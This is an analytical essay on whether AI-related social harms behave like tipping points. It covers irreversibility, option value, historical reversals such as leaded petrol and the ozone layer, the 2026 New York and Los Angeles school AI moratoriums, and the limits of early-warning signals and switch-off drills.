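The social case that gave researchers the term "tipping point" is disputed. In the 1950s the political scientist Morton Grodzins described American neighbourhoods that changed from mostly white to mostly Black once the non-white share passed a certain level, and the economist Thomas Schelling later modelled the process. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, cite later evidence against this model. They argue that social changes that look sudden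 often have causes going back decades, and that attributing them to one final trigger hides those causes.

They also complain that researchers now apply the term to ocean currents, social cohesion, electric cars and food waste, which have little in common. They propose saying separately whether a change is abrupt, whether it amplifies itself and whether it is irreversible. They suspect that talk of tipping points encourages fatalism, but the evidence is thin. In one experiment they cite, people who read about climate tipping points felt no less able to control climate change than people who read about steady warming.

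Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, had already tried to narrow the term. They found 23 features in the definitions that researchers use and reduced them to four conditions:

- The system has more than one stable state.
- The change between them is abrupt, or out of proportion to its cause.
- Feedbacks within the system drive the change and then stabilise the new state.
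- The change is hard to reverse on a timescale that matters to people.

A bank run that ends in closure meets all four criteria. Many other social changes fail the last one, because opinions can swing back and revolutions can be undone, as Milkoreit and colleagues note. They add that it is often unclear whether a society has distinct stable states. None of the social science papers in their sample applied the mathematics of tipping points, and some used the vocabulary only as a metaphor.

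Milkoreit later joined a large group of tipping-point researchers in replying to such criticism. In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, they (Abrams, Pereira et al., 2026) keep the term but require self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. By this test, the spread of smartphones was not a tipping point because it had no sharp threshold, even though people bought them partly because others had and now find them hard to give up.

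One test for whether feedback can create a tipping point is whether each unit of change causes at least one more. If each unit causes only 0.9 more, an initial change of 1 grows to a total of 10 and then stops. If each causes 1.1 more, the change keeps growing until something else limits it. Feedback can therefore make an AI harm ten times worse without creating a tipping point. Hardly anyone has measured whether this ratio is above or below 1 for social feedbacks.

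Abrams and colleagues accept that a single number is usually too simple to describe a threshold. Depending on temperature, rainfall and fire, the Amazon rainforest might survive the loss of half its trees or collapse after losing a fifth. Letting thresholds vary with conditions answers the objection that they are hard to specify, but it also makes claims about them harder to refute. The moving thresholds of the Silicon Boundaries project have the same problem.

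The Global Systems Institute answers doubts about social tipping mainly with examples of welcome change, and maintains that a minority can tip a majority if feedback amplifies its influence. Its best example is solar power, where the price of panels has fallen by a quarter each time installed capacity doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by 94%. This feedback is unusually well measured, but the price falls smoothly, so any threshold would have to come from something else, such as the point where solar becomes cheaper than coal. The institute also concedes that some countries and industries, including finance, have recently backed away from their climate commitments. A commitment is easier to abandon when others are abandoning theirs, but manufacturers would still know how to make cheap panels.

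### Which AI harms resemble a bank run

The evidence for thresholds is strongest where people gain by doing what others do, have to guess what that will be, and can change course quickly. It is much weaker for slow institutional decline, such as the loss of skills, budgets or professional standards, partly because such decline takes decades and nobody can run experiments on whole ministries. Thresholds may also be rarer in these cases, because people have time to notice and respond, and different institutions decline at different speeds. Slow decline can still end in a sudden crisis, as when banks let their reserves shrink for years and then face a run.

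The AI harms differ in how much they depend on such guesses:

- Failures shared by many AI systems come closest, because a joint failure at several banks could start an ordinary run among their customers.
- Seizures of power also depend on guesses, since soldiers and officials are more likely to refuse an order if they expect others to refuse, and AI could reduce the number of people whose refusal matters.
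- Trust in recordings fits only partly, because a newsroom can find out whether its own readers believe its footage without guessing what other newsrooms will do.
- A question-and-answer site could tip, since people post where they expect answers, but a student deciding whether to study makes no such guess, so the case for a collapse of knowledge in general is weaker.
- Shared opinions could lock in most easily on matters of pure convention, where no outside evidence can show that the group is wrong.
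- Dependence on AI within institutions is mostly slow decline, although managers who automate because they expect their rivals to do so could speed it up.
- Model collapse involves no guessing about other people, and turns on what data developers keep.
- Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse needs many of these processes to reinforce one another, and the evidence supports sudden tipping in only a few of them.

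## Costly to reverse is not the same as irreversible

A society can repair damage after passing a tipping point, and it can suffer permanent losses without passing one. Writers on AI often call harm permanent when they have only given reasons to think it is hard to undo. One example is the claim that model collapse is "irreversible", which is true only if nobody has kept the original text.

Any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction, as the legal scholar Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010). It is more useful to call a harm irreversible only if nobody could undo it within a stated period, whatever money people could spend or disruption they could bear. A harm is merely costly to reverse if someone can estimate the money, time or disruption that undoing it would take.

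Anyone who calls a harm irreversible should therefore say who cannot recover, over what period and at what cost. A student who let a chatbot do a year of her algebra cannot catch up before an exam next week, but she could with a few months of tutoring. If a million students did the same, the country might not have enough tutors for them all.

### Four kinds of damage

Some physical losses can't be reversed with any amount of money, such as when a patient dies during a hospital outage or an AI agent deletes the only copy of a record.

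Other damage takes work to reverse, but one organisation can do it by itself. The Pentagon spent about seven months removing Claude, and an insurer that closed its claims department can hire and train a new one.

Some repairs pay off for those who make them only if many act together. Suppose that training junior staff costs a firm 3 units. Because staff change jobs, the extra skilled workers are worth 1 unit to each of the ten firms in the industry. A firm that trains alone loses 2. If all ten train, each pays 3 and gains 10. The industry can afford to rebuild its skills, but it may never do so unless the firms agree to train or a government requires it.

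The most serious damage destroys what people would need to repair it. If everyone who could run a power grid by hand has retired, nobody is left to train replacements. A court could strike down a leader's unlawful surveillance, but not after the leader has used it to control the judges. Fact-checkers can correct a false story only while enough people believe them.

### How repair becomes impossible

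Gradual harm could become permanent mainly by damaging the means of repair. The owner of the pasture can always reseed it, because overgrazing doesn't destroy seed stored elsewhere. But when people repair a system with what is left of it, each further loss also slows the repair.

Suppose that a system starts with 100 units of capacity, such as trained staff, and that each surviving unit can restore one lost unit a year. The restored units don't help until the repair is finished. The last column includes 10 units of outside help.

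| Capacity lost | Repair time without help | Repair time with outside help |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 50% | 1 year | 10 months |
| 90% | 9 years | 4.5 years |
| 99% | 99 years | 9 years |
| 100% | Never | 10 years |

Repairing a 50% loss takes a year, but repairing a 99% loss takes 90 years longer than repairing a 90% loss. Steady decline can therefore make quickly repairable damage impossible to repair, without any sudden change. If restored units helped repair the rest, repair would be faster, but a total loss would still be permanent without outside help.

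Outside help makes the most difference when the loss is nearly complete. A hospital that has lost its radiologists can hire from another hospital, and a country can recruit abroad. Humanity as a whole has no outsiders to turn to, so a claim of permanent loss becomes more plausible as the damage spreads to everyone who could have helped. Manuals, archives and a few people who still practise the old methods can take the place of outsiders, and could allow recovery in ten years from a loss that would otherwise be permanent.

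The US nuclear weapons programme's experience with Fogbank, a classified material, suggests that even a nearly complete loss of skill can be reversible. The programme needed to make Fogbank in the 2000s but had last produced it in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. The programme succeeded partly because it still had chemists, laboratories and money, so the case is little evidence about a loss that affects those too.

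No study covered so far has shown that AI has destroyed a society's means of repair. The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing this, but they did not establish a lasting loss of skill. The risk seems greater for skills that few people have and that they can only learn from one another.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests a practical test for dependence on AI: whether people could take back the work they have delegated. An organisation with the legal right and physical access to switch a system off may still be unable to use that authority in practice because it has no workable alternative. The paper also distinguishes stopping an AI system from stopping the process it belongs to, because other systems and people may already have acted on the system's output.

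### What keeping an option open is worth

Since the 1970s, economists have studied decisions that are hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much future generations will value it. People can still develop the area later if they preserve it now, but they cannot undo development. Preserving it therefore has extra value, because people can use what they learn in the meantime. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. The argument holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome.

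Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

Suppose an agency can adopt an AI system now or wait a year (the numbers here are invented). Adopting now earns $10 million in the first year. By next year, everyone will know how well such systems work. There is an 80% chance that further use will be worth $50 million, and a 20% chance that it will cost $200 million unless the agency withdraws the system, which costs $R million.

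If the agency waits, it adopts only after good news, so its expected gain is 0.8 × 50 = 40. If it adopts now, its expected gain is 10 + 40 − 0.2 × R, where R is the cost of withdrawing after bad news. This formula holds as long as R is less than 200, the loss that withdrawing would avoid.

| Cost of withdrawal (R) | Expected value of adopting now | Expected value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
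| 0 | 50 | 40 | Adopt now |
| 25 | 45 | 40 | Adopt now |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | Either |
| 100 | 30 | 40 | Wait |
| 200 or more | 10 | 40 | Wait |

Adopting now is better only if R is below 50. At 100, the agency could undo its mistake completely but should still wait. Above 200, it would leave the system in place and accept the loss, just as it would if withdrawal were impossible. For this decision, irreversibility is equivalent to a very high R, and a much lower R is enough to justify waiting. Advocates of caution therefore don't always need to prove that a harm would be permanent.

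Permanence does not always justify waiting, either. If the chance of bad news were below 5%, the agency should adopt now even if it could never withdraw, because the expected loss would be less than the 10 it would gain in the first year.

The example also shows the value of information when withdrawal is impossible. If the agency had to decide next year without any news, adopting then would be worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200, which is zero. If the news will arrive before then, waiting is worth 40, so the quasi-option value is 40. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on business investment uses a related measure, which compares waiting with having to choose today between adopting and never adopting. That choice is worth 10, so the option to wait is worth 30. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two measures are related. In this example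 they differ by the 10 that the agency gives up by waiting.

The argument for waiting holds only if the agency will learn more without using the system. If it has to use the system to learn, a small trial is better. With R at 200, a trial in a tenth of its offices would earn 1 now and lose at most 20 later. The trial's expected value is 1 + 40 − 4 = 37, compared with 10 for full adoption.

The agency can also influence R. If staff leave after the system arrives, withdrawal may cost 25 in the first year and 100 a few years later, even though nobody decided to make it more expensive. An agency that will adopt the system anyway could spend up to 15 to keep R at 25 instead of 100 and still be better off.

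The figure for the loss is the weakest point of such calculations. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, from the loss of something distinctive and irreplaceable. A figure of 200 may be reasonable for a failed computer system, but it is much harder to defend any figure for a language that nobody speaks any more, or for people's ability to choose their own government.

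### What it took to undo earlier choices

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. The United States started to cut it back in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. The US phase-out helped reduce average blood lead among Americans by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. An official US analysis from 1985 put refiners' costs at about $600 million for the following year and the benefits at several times that amount. Society reversed its exposure to lead, but many children whose brains had already been damaged were harmed permanently.

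Countries had to act together to stop the gases that damage the ozone layer, because none could protect the ozone above it alone. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have phased out about 99% of the production and use of the gases it controls. Richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. The gases stay in the air for decades, so scientists expect ozone over the Antarctic to return to its 1980 level only around 2066. The damage can be reversed, but it takes about 80 years and could not be done in ten. The agreement also depended on independent measurement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

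Replacing Huawei's telecoms equipment shows how uncertain the cost of a reversal can be, even when everyone knows what the work involves. In 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. It expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small carriers replace Chinese equipment, but their approved claims came to about $5 billion. Congress provided the rest only in December 2024.

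In all three cases, people had or could develop a substitute, and the harm left the means of repair intact. Refiners could still make unleaded petrol despite the lead in the air, and laboratories could still measure the ozone layer as it thinned. These cases are good evidence that societies can abandon a widely used technology, but weak evidence about a harm that damages the institutions people would use to respond.

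### Two school districts switch off AI

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States tried to reverse students' use of generative AI. New York City imposed a one-year moratorium from preschool to eighth grade, affecting nearly 600,000 students (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). It made exceptions for groups such as students with disabilities and allowed trials with up to 50,000 high-school students. Los Angeles went further by pausing generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026).

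Los Angeles switched off AI tools quickly, and software was blocking them on student laptops and tablets by the time officials announced the policy, according to Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. New York took longer to work out which tools to switch off. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that, days before classes began, it was still unclear which tools the ban covered. By late October the city had listed 38 products, including a chatbot built by its own education department, and some companies disputed their inclusion, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026).

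Neither district appears to have published what its ban costs, and the bans cover only part of students' AI use. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) considers it very difficult, maybe impossible, to turn off generative AI across a whole district. The newsletter writer Ross notes in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* (2026) that students can also use chatbots on their own phones and accounts.

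Past bans suggest that a school policy is easy to reverse in either direction. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York followed a month later. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace ChatGPT, and that August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if the districts lift the new restrictions, so these may be harder to undo than the permission was.

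There are no results yet. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the city is still developing a limited evaluation plan for the trials, and a coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts will make recommendations in April 2027. A pause has option value only if somebody learns from it. The trials involve only high-school students, so they will provide little evidence about whether AI helps or harms an eight-year-old. Comparing similar classes with and without a tool, at the ages the ban covers, would be more useful.

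Schools could reverse course partly because they had adopted AI recently. Most still have teachers who taught before ChatGPT existed and know how to run a class without it. A similar ban in 2040 could be much harder, particularly since New York's teachers can still use AI to plan lessons and new teachers may never learn to plan without it.

### When to act before the damage is certain

Many laws and treaties give special weight to irreversible harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) describes weak versions of the precautionary principle like this one as sensible, because they merely allow regulators to act on incomplete evidence.

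*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects the strong version of the principle, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein argues that this version "leads in no direction at all", because strict regulation, inaction and everything in between all create risks. The school bans are an example. A child who relies on a chatbot may not learn to write well, while a child barred from using one may miss a year of good tutoring, and neither gets that school year back. If any possible irreversible loss were enough to forbid a policy, the principle would forbid both banning chatbots and allowing them.

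The case for keeping options open still holds despite this objection, because it compares the risks of pausing with the risks of going ahead. A school district can end a pause after a year, but if it allows widespread AI use and teachers change how they teach, undoing that would take longer. The comparison favours a pause only if this difference outweighs the benefits students would miss.

A recent forum proposal for AI governance would instead set an irreversibility baseline. A harm crosses it if no intervention could restore a working equivalent of what was lost, it changes trust or credibility across many decisions, and it spreads faster than any central authority can correct it. Harms above the baseline would need to be prevented, for example by limits built into AI systems, because fines and investigations would come too late. The proposal is right that severity and irreversibility are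 different, and that punishing a company doesn't restore what it destroyed.

But the baseline classifies known cases poorly. Ozone loss spread across the world and will take most of a century to repair, but it fails the second condition because it didn't happen through a change in trust, even though prevention was the right response. The 2008 financial crisis destroyed trust between banks faster than regulators could respond, and in the first months it might have seemed to meet all three conditions. Governments then restored a working banking system at great cost.

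The proposal counts a harm as irreversible if nobody can repair it within a timeframe relevant to policy, which could mean five years or fifty. It then treats repair as impossible, although it has shown only that repair would be slow. One of its examples is defamation by AI. A false accusation may follow someone for life because corrections never reach everyone who heard it. The harm to that person may well be permanent, but it doesn't follow that society has permanently lost the ability to tell true accusations from false ones.

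The baseline also sets a sharp cutoff where the agency's decision has none. At an R of 100, the agency should hold back even though it could fully repair the harm, while a small permanent loss may be worth risking for a large benefit. Regulators would do better to estimate the cost of repair, who would pay it and whether delay would increase it.

### Severe disruption and permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter standard for claims about civilisation as a whole. A collapse is irreversible only if the survivors have permanently lost what they would need to rebuild enough capacity for a viable future, even one without today's institutions or technology. This avoids a weakness of the forum proposal, because a society can recover by doing the same job in a different way, as newspapers did when they made faking a disgrace.

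The paper also distinguishes slow recovery from impossible recovery. If a society hasn't recovered after 50 years, that shows only that recovery has failed for 50 years. Calling the damage permanent also requires explaining why every realistic route to recovery is closed. Even a very low estimated chance of recovery does not mean the loss is irreversible.

By this standard, most of the AI harms people worry about would be severe but not permanent. An outage that closed every bank for a month would be a disaster, but people would still have records, engineers and governments to help them recover. The strongest candidate for permanent harm is a regime that used AI to remove every means of replacing it.

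The standard is more useful for rejecting weak claims than for deciding what to do. The paper proposes no numerical threshold for enough capacity, and nobody can observe that a loss will last forever. A government that waited for proof of permanence would act too late. It could still act because of the size of the harm, since preventing a 200-year collapse would be very valuable even if people eventually recovered.

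Permanent loss also should not be dismissed just because people have repaired most harms so far. If humanity had faced 20 disasters, each with an independent 10% chance of being permanent, it would still have had about a 12% chance of recovering from all of them. The record is also biased, because a disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to count it. Kasirzadeh argues that past recoveries took place in less connected societies, so one region could often recover with help from another.

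Even the share of disasters that people recover from can mislead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that this share can fall while the world becomes safer. Suppose that 90 of 100 possible disasters are recoverable and 10 are permanent, and that a safeguard prevents 60 of the recoverable ones and 2 of the permanent ones. The recoverable share falls from 90% to 79%, although there are fewer disasters of both kinds.

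## Whether a threshold could be seen in advance

In the overgrazed pasture, slower recovery of the vegetation is a sign that collapse is near, while the amount of vegetation gives little warning. As a system approaches this kind of threshold, it takes longer to recover from small shocks. This is called critical slowing down, and most attempts to predict tipping points depend on it.

### Why recovery slows down

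As grazing nears the threshold, the pasture recovers more slowly from a small loss of plants, because regrowth exceeds what the herd eats by a smaller margin. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives the typical recovery time as 1/k, where k is the recovery rate, or how quickly a small deviation fades.

An observer can estimate k without waiting for a large disturbance, because small random shocks happen all the time. In the simplest model, these shocks keep the same average size and each one fades at rate k. The correlation between successive readings is e^(−k), and the variance, a measure of how widely readings scatter, is proportional to 1/k. If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90, because most of the last deviation remains at the next reading. The variance rises tenfold, because new shocks arrive before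 old ones have faded.

The table applies these formulas to the pasture. It is an illustrative calculation for small shocks.

| Grazing pressure c | Vegetation | Recovery rate k | Time for a small loss to halve | Correlation between readings | Variance, relative to c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 3.6 | 0.82 | 4.1 |
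| 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.04 | 18 | 0.96 | 20 |

A small loss takes twelve times as long to halve at c = 2.6 as at c = 2.0. Most of this increase comes close to the threshold. At c = 2.5, grazing is only 4% below the threshold, but the halving time is still a fifth of its value at c = 2.6.

### Where the signal appeared

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the pressure. In 2010 Drake and Griffen gradually reduced the food of some laboratory populations of water fleas and kept it constant for others. The underfed populations showed signs of slowing down about eight generations before extinction became inevitable. In another experiment, ecologists gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake until its food web changed, and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

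Archaeologists have looked for similar signs in human societies. In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016) examined two societies in the US Southwest and found that the variance in settlement size rose before each society was transformed. But nobody could measure how quickly these societies recovered from small shocks.

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 years of research and found that early warnings had performed well in most of the published case studies. This result is less reassuring given that many researchers choose a case because it ended in a collapse.

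Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that testing warning signals only on systems known to have collapsed can mislead. They simulated populations under constant conditions, with nothing pushing them towards a threshold. A few still collapsed through an unlucky run of deaths. Of 266 populations that collapsed this way, many showed a stronger rise in variance and correlation beforehand than otherwise identical populations that survived. A population drifting towards extinction produces a string of readings in the same direction, which looks like slow recovery.

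Boettiger and Hastings argue that the signals were wrong even though these populations did collapse, because at the time of the forecast each population was still more likely to return to normal. The signals look reliable only to someone who already knows which populations died out. To find out how often a warning is wrong, researchers also have to monitor systems that don't tip.

### Tests that included the survivors

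Early warning signals did much worse on lakes, in a test that included stable cases. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used plankton records of 9 to 30 years from nine lakes. Only some of the sudden changes in these records looked like true tipping points, and most indicators predicted those tipping points no better than chance. A machine-learning tool called EWSNet recognised about 90% of the records that were heading for a tipping point, but it correctly identified only 20% of the other records with monthly data and 6% with yearly data. A version that rescaled the data missed about 90% of the tipping points.

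More recently, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) examined ten honey bee colonies, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. Sensors recorded each hive's temperature every 20 minutes. The researchers scored each indicator by how often it ranked a collapsing colony above a surviving one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. With daily averages, correlation scored 0.48 and variance 0.32. A falling average temperature did best, at 0.57, or 0.66 with the full data. Ten colonies are too few for precise scores. In simulations of colonies heading for collapse, however, the signals became statistically significant only after about four years, whereas infested colonies can die within one or two.

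Critical slowing down does not seem to precede financial crashes, which are often used as an example of tipping. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined the Dow Jones share index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Variance rose strongly before each crash, but the correlation between successive readings did not. In the simple model, larger shocks raise the variance without affecting the correlation, while slower recovery raises both. Guttal and colleagues therefore think the markets crashed because the shocks grew, not because the markets were close to a threshold.

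Rising variance could still be a useful warning. In 115 years of data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods when it rose strongly. Five came before the four great crashes, four came before smaller crises, and seven were followed by neither. This count is generous because it includes a signal that began three years before the 1929 crash. They also found that variability rose in the NASDAQ and the main German index in the four years to September 2015, and wrote that a crisis might follow if the rise continued. No crash on the scale of 2008 came in the next four years.

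*Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse*, a 2020 study of cryptocurrencies, reports that rising variability was an effective warning of price collapses. It attributes the rise to slow recovery, but larger shocks could also have caused it.

### Collapse without a signal

Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues write in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) that most methods for seeing a threshold in advance assume that pressure builds slowly and random shocks stay small. A single large shock breaks the second assumption. At c = 2.5, the pasture's slow recovery shows that it is vulnerable, but not whether a drought will come next year. For AI, a long outage or a new capability could be such a shock.

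The first assumption fails when conditions change too fast. In the model of a system that trails behind moving conditions, the force pulling it back stays equally strong until the system has fallen too far behind. Small deviations therefore fade as quickly as ever right up to the collapse. An observer could see the system falling behind only by knowing where the safe state had moved. Dakos and colleagues note that some systems may show warning signs before tipping this way, but that tipping caused by random shocks is probably unpredictable.

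Even slowly building pressure may not produce a warning signal before a collapse. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found simple ecological models in which the usual indicators do not change beforehand. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, show that variance and correlation fall as the danger rises in models where the range of safe conditions narrows while the pull towards its centre gets stronger. False alarms also occur. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals but have no tipping point.

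A signal can also appear where people aren't watching. Hastings and colleagues describe chains in which pressure on one system tips a second system that depends on it. Measurements of the first system alone then contain no warning. Similarly, statistics on an AI service's reliability would not measure whether its customers had lost the ability to work without it.

### Why most alarms would be false

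Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms if few systems are in danger. In an invented example, a regulator monitors 1,000 institutions, 2% of which are near a threshold. A test that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would raise 114 alarms, 98 of them false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a threshold | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not near a threshold | 98 | 882 | 980 |
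| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are true. If 20% of the institutions were near a threshold, about two-thirds of the same test's alarms would be true. A test that raised alarms as readily as EWSNet did on the monthly lake data would raise about 800, of which about 2% would be true, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from an alarm.

A stricter test for warning signs raises fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Boettiger and Hastings's *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) argues that researchers should measure this trade-off before relying on an indicator. It also finds that reliable detection can be difficult even when the system behaves as the theory assumes.

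An alarm that is 14% likely to be true can still justify a modest response, such as a second test, because it raises the probability of danger sevenfold. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it would flag about 13 of the 16 endangered institutions and 10 of the 98 safe ones, so 57% of the remaining alarms would be true. Closing an institution or banning a product on the first alarm would be much harder to defend.

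### What could be measured for AI

Several of the ways in which AI might cause a collapse involve something that researchers could measure regularly, though few do so yet.

| Concern | What to measure | Longest useful record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in recordings | Share of authentic videos that people believe | Yearly polls on trust in news | The polls don't ask about recordings |
| Shared knowledge | Questions, answers and edits that people contribute | Wikipedia since 2001, Stack Overflow since 2008 | Work that moves to private chats disappears from the count |
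| Dependence on AI | Essential work that staff can do by hand | Medical studies lasting months | No regular series |
| Shared errors | Share of questions that all leading models get wrong | Separate tests in recent years | Both the models and the questions change |
| Reliance on one supplier | Share of critical services that would stop if it failed | Occasional surveys of British financial firms since 2019 | Firms may not know which model their own suppliers use |

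Critical slowing down applies only to some of these. Shared errors and reliance on one supplier indicate how large a shock could be, not how quickly society would recover from it. Trust is a better candidate, because a weekly survey on whether people believe authentic videos could measure how far belief fell after a widely publicised fake and how long it took to return. If recovery took two weeks one year and six weeks the next, after similar fakes, that would be a reason for concern.

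Yearly polls are far too infrequent to reveal a threshold in advance. With only ten readings, the margin of error around a true correlation of 0.37 would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.9, so researchers with a decade of data could hardly distinguish a healthy system from one near collapse. More frequent polls help only up to a point, because if trust takes years to recover from a shock, researchers have to track it for many years no matter how often they poll.

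AI has changed faster than that. A yearly survey could have taken only about four readings between ChatGPT's release and December 2026. Stack Overflow has daily data that go back far enough, but the number of questions fell too quickly to fit the theory's assumption that pressure builds slowly. The decline was also easy to see without a subtle statistic. The level itself may be the most useful thing to watch, as with the falling temperature of the beehives.

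Proverbio and colleagues ask three questions about any warning signal: whether the system can tip at all, whether the available data can show the signal, and whether the signal improves prediction. For most AI harms, it is still unknown whether the system can tip. The Silicon Boundaries project is still developing its indicators. Kasirzadeh suggests using expert consensus and lessons from history to set thresholds, and updating them regularly.

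### Warnings that change what they predict

Unlike lakes, people respond to forecasts about themselves, and sometimes their response makes a collapse more likely. In the earlier example of a bank that could pay only 20 of its 100 savers in cash, a public warning that frightened 21 of them into withdrawing would start the predicted run. American bank supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. Similarly, announcing that the public no longer believes real videos could help liars dismiss real videos as fake.

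A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a hospital learns that its doctors are losing a skill and makes them practise, they may keep it. The warning has then served its purpose, but it looks wrong afterwards. Suppose half of the 16 institutions that the regulator correctly warned repair themselves in response. Only 8 of the 114 alarms would then come before a collapse, so the test's apparent success rate would fall from 14% to 7%, and a critic could cite that as a reason to ignore future alarms.

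To judge such a warning system fairly, researchers would have to record what people did after each alarm. They could also keep some forecasts sealed until the outcome was known, although this would be hard to justify if a warning might prevent serious harm.

### Testing resilience directly

Measuring recovery after a known shock is the most direct way to detect critical slowing down. Dakos and colleagues point out that this requires a well-defined disturbance and a clear idea of the system's normal state, and real systems don't always have either. A switch-off drill, in which an organisation turns off its AI for a set period, provides both. The organisation measures how much essential work its staff complete and how long they take to clear the backlog.

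Predicting a failure from drills takes far fewer readings than predicting it from statistical signals. In the earlier example of an office gradually losing its manual capacity, three yearly drills would let a manager predict when staff could no longer do all the essential work. The manager wouldn't need to know whether a tipping point existed, because losing the ability to do essential work is worth preventing either way. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring the stability of lakes instead of trying to predict tipping points.

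Stress tests like those central banks run estimate the effect of a large shock, usually by calculation. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged British regulators to run AI-specific stress tests. The size of the shock matters because quick recovery from small shocks doesn't prove that a system could survive a large one. In Titus and Gelbaum's models, a system recovers faster from small shocks as the largest shock it can survive gets smaller.

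Financial regulators have gone furthest in requiring such tests. Since March 2025, British banks and insurers must be able to keep important services within set limits during severe but plausible disruptions. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to test their systems, and requires the most important firms to undergo simulated cyberattacks at least every three years. Neither set of rules specifically requires staff to show that they can work without AI, and no regulator appears to run regular AI switch-off drills.

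Drills also have limits that better rules would not remove:

- Staff may prepare for a drill they know about, while a surprise drill in a hospital could harm patients.
- A one-day drill doesn't show what happens in the third week of an outage, when people are tired and postponed work has become urgent.
- A hospital may pass by borrowing staff from its neighbours, which would be impossible if they had all lost the same AI. Only a joint drill would reveal this.
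- Nobody can safely destroy public trust in recordings, or stage an attempted coup, to see whether society recovers.

Partial tests are possible even for trust. A newsroom could mix fakes with authentic clips from its archive, then measure how many its staff judged correctly and how long they took. That would test how well the newsroom can verify footage, but not whether audiences would believe its conclusions.

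Incident reports can provide evidence from disturbances that happen anyway. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. These rules mainly cover failures of the models or of their developers' safeguards, so the reports may not show that a hospital struggled for a week without its AI.

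The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. If organisations start reporting 40% of incidents instead of 20%, the count doubles even though nothing has become less safe. The count may also stay low while resilience declines, as in Vredenburgh's example of banks before a financial crisis. Recovery times would be more informative. If a hospital took two hours to recover from outages one year and two days to recover from similar outages the next, it would have evidence that recovery was slowing down, even if the number of outages had not changed.
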